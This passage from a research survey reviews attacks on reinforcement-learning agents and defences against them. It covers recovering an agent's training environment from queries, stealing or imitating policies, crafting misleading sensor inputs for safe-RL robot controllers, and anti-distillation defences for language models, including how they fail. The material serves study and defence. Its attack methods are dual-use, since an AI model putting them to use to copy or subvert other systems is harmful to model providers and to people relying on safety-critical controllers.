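In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents to find their way around 20 floor plans, each 7 by 7 squares. An agent sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions and chose among five actions. The attacker could only query the policy, but knew the rewards, the position of the goal and some general rules, such as that walls are one square thick.

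The attack starts with random floor plans. For each plan, the attacker works out the best policy and counts how often it agrees with the agent's answers. The attacker then keeps the plans that agree most, combines pairs of them, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. This correctly recovered 89.6% of the 49 squares for deterministic agents and 95.8% for randomised ones. Picking the best of many random plans recovered 61% and 69%, respectively.

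The randomised agents revealed more because the attacker could see the exact probability of every action. The attack treated two sets of probabilities as equal if they were within a distance of 0.02. An attacker who saw only the drawn actions would need up to about 2,000 draws in each situation to estimate the probabilities that accurately. The result therefore supports hiding the probabilities but isn't evidence against randomising.

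Pan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which of several known environments an agent had trained in. The attacker ran the policy in each environment and compared its rewards with those of policies it had trained itself. It identified the correct environment 81% to 82% of the time for two simulated robots with six possible designs each, 89% for a walking robot with nine variants, and 94% for a racing car with five possible road surfaces. Pan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents trained in many different environments would reveal less because they would have to learn the task instead of memorising one place.

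### Copying a policy

An observer can also train a working copy of an agent from its behaviour. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) gave another in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an imitator on intercepted states and actions. Both teams used their copies to design attacks on the original agent.

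Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, assumed that the attacker doesn't know how the agent was trained. The attacker first uses a sequence of up to 200 actions to predict which of five training algorithms produced the policy. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this prediction was right 82% of the time. The attacker then trains a copy with the same algorithm until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the agent's. The best copies earned as much reward as the original and matched its behaviour with 97% fidelity, while copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely did well. Balancing a pole is a very easy task with only two actions, so these figures may not carry over to a patrol.

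Later attacks need less information. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks that extract such policies are still few, but one, Stealthy Imitation, learns which situations to ask about as it runs. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), an attacker learned enough from only 20 recorded runs to design misleading sensor readings for simulated robots. In one driving task, these readings caused about twice as many safety costs as random errors of the same size.

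If an agent randomises each action separately, an observer needs more sightings to learn the probabilities, but a copy that uses them will perform exactly as well as the original.

#### Switching between several policies

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) proposed a defence that makes a copy of the agent fail even with unlimited data. The agent has several policies and picks one at random for each run. Suppose one policy passes a building on the left and another passes it on the right. A copy based only on how often the agent turns each way at each point will start left, turn back to the right and perhaps never get past the building.

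Their method trains the policies together to earn as much reward as possible while making this kind of copy earn as little as possible. They tested it with two policies on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent loses a point for every step on the way to a goal. The best ordinary policy averaged −9 points, the pair trained this way −16.2, and a copy trained on a million steps −44.3. The defence made the agent take about 80% longer, and the copy took nearly three times as long as the agent. Two policies with about the same reward but without this training gave no protection, because their copy did as well as they did.

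The defence depends on the observer ignoring the agent's earlier moves. As with the mixture of misleading policies, the first few moves can reveal which policy the agent picked. When Zhan and colleagues trained their policies against an observer that took earlier moves into account, they got either good policies with good copies or poor policies with poor copies. So this defence greatly reduces the agent's reward and probably wouldn't stop a competent copier.

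#### Protecting language models from copying

More recent work of this kind has mostly concerned language models, where a rival can train its own model on another model's replies. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the original model's word probabilities so that its replies are still likely but make bad training data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) compares this with raising the temperature, which adds untargeted randomness. When either method lowered the original model's accuracy by about 20%, antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on its replies by about 40%, while the higher temperature hardly affected it.

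Even the targeted version may fail if the copier goes on to train the copy by trial and error. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this failure in tests on small models.

Some newer methods avoid the loss in performance. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) alters the images in published recordings of robots but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. Other researchers can still use the recordings to evaluate existing policies, but a new policy trained on them fails.

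In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) change only the random draws behind a model's replies. Each account still gets independent replies with the usual probabilities. But when different accounts send similar requests, the system uses related draws, so a copier who spreads requests over many accounts collects less varied data than expected. In their experiments, this made the copied models substantially worse. It shouldn't hinder a copier who can collect enough replies through one account, so the provider would also have to limit requests per account.
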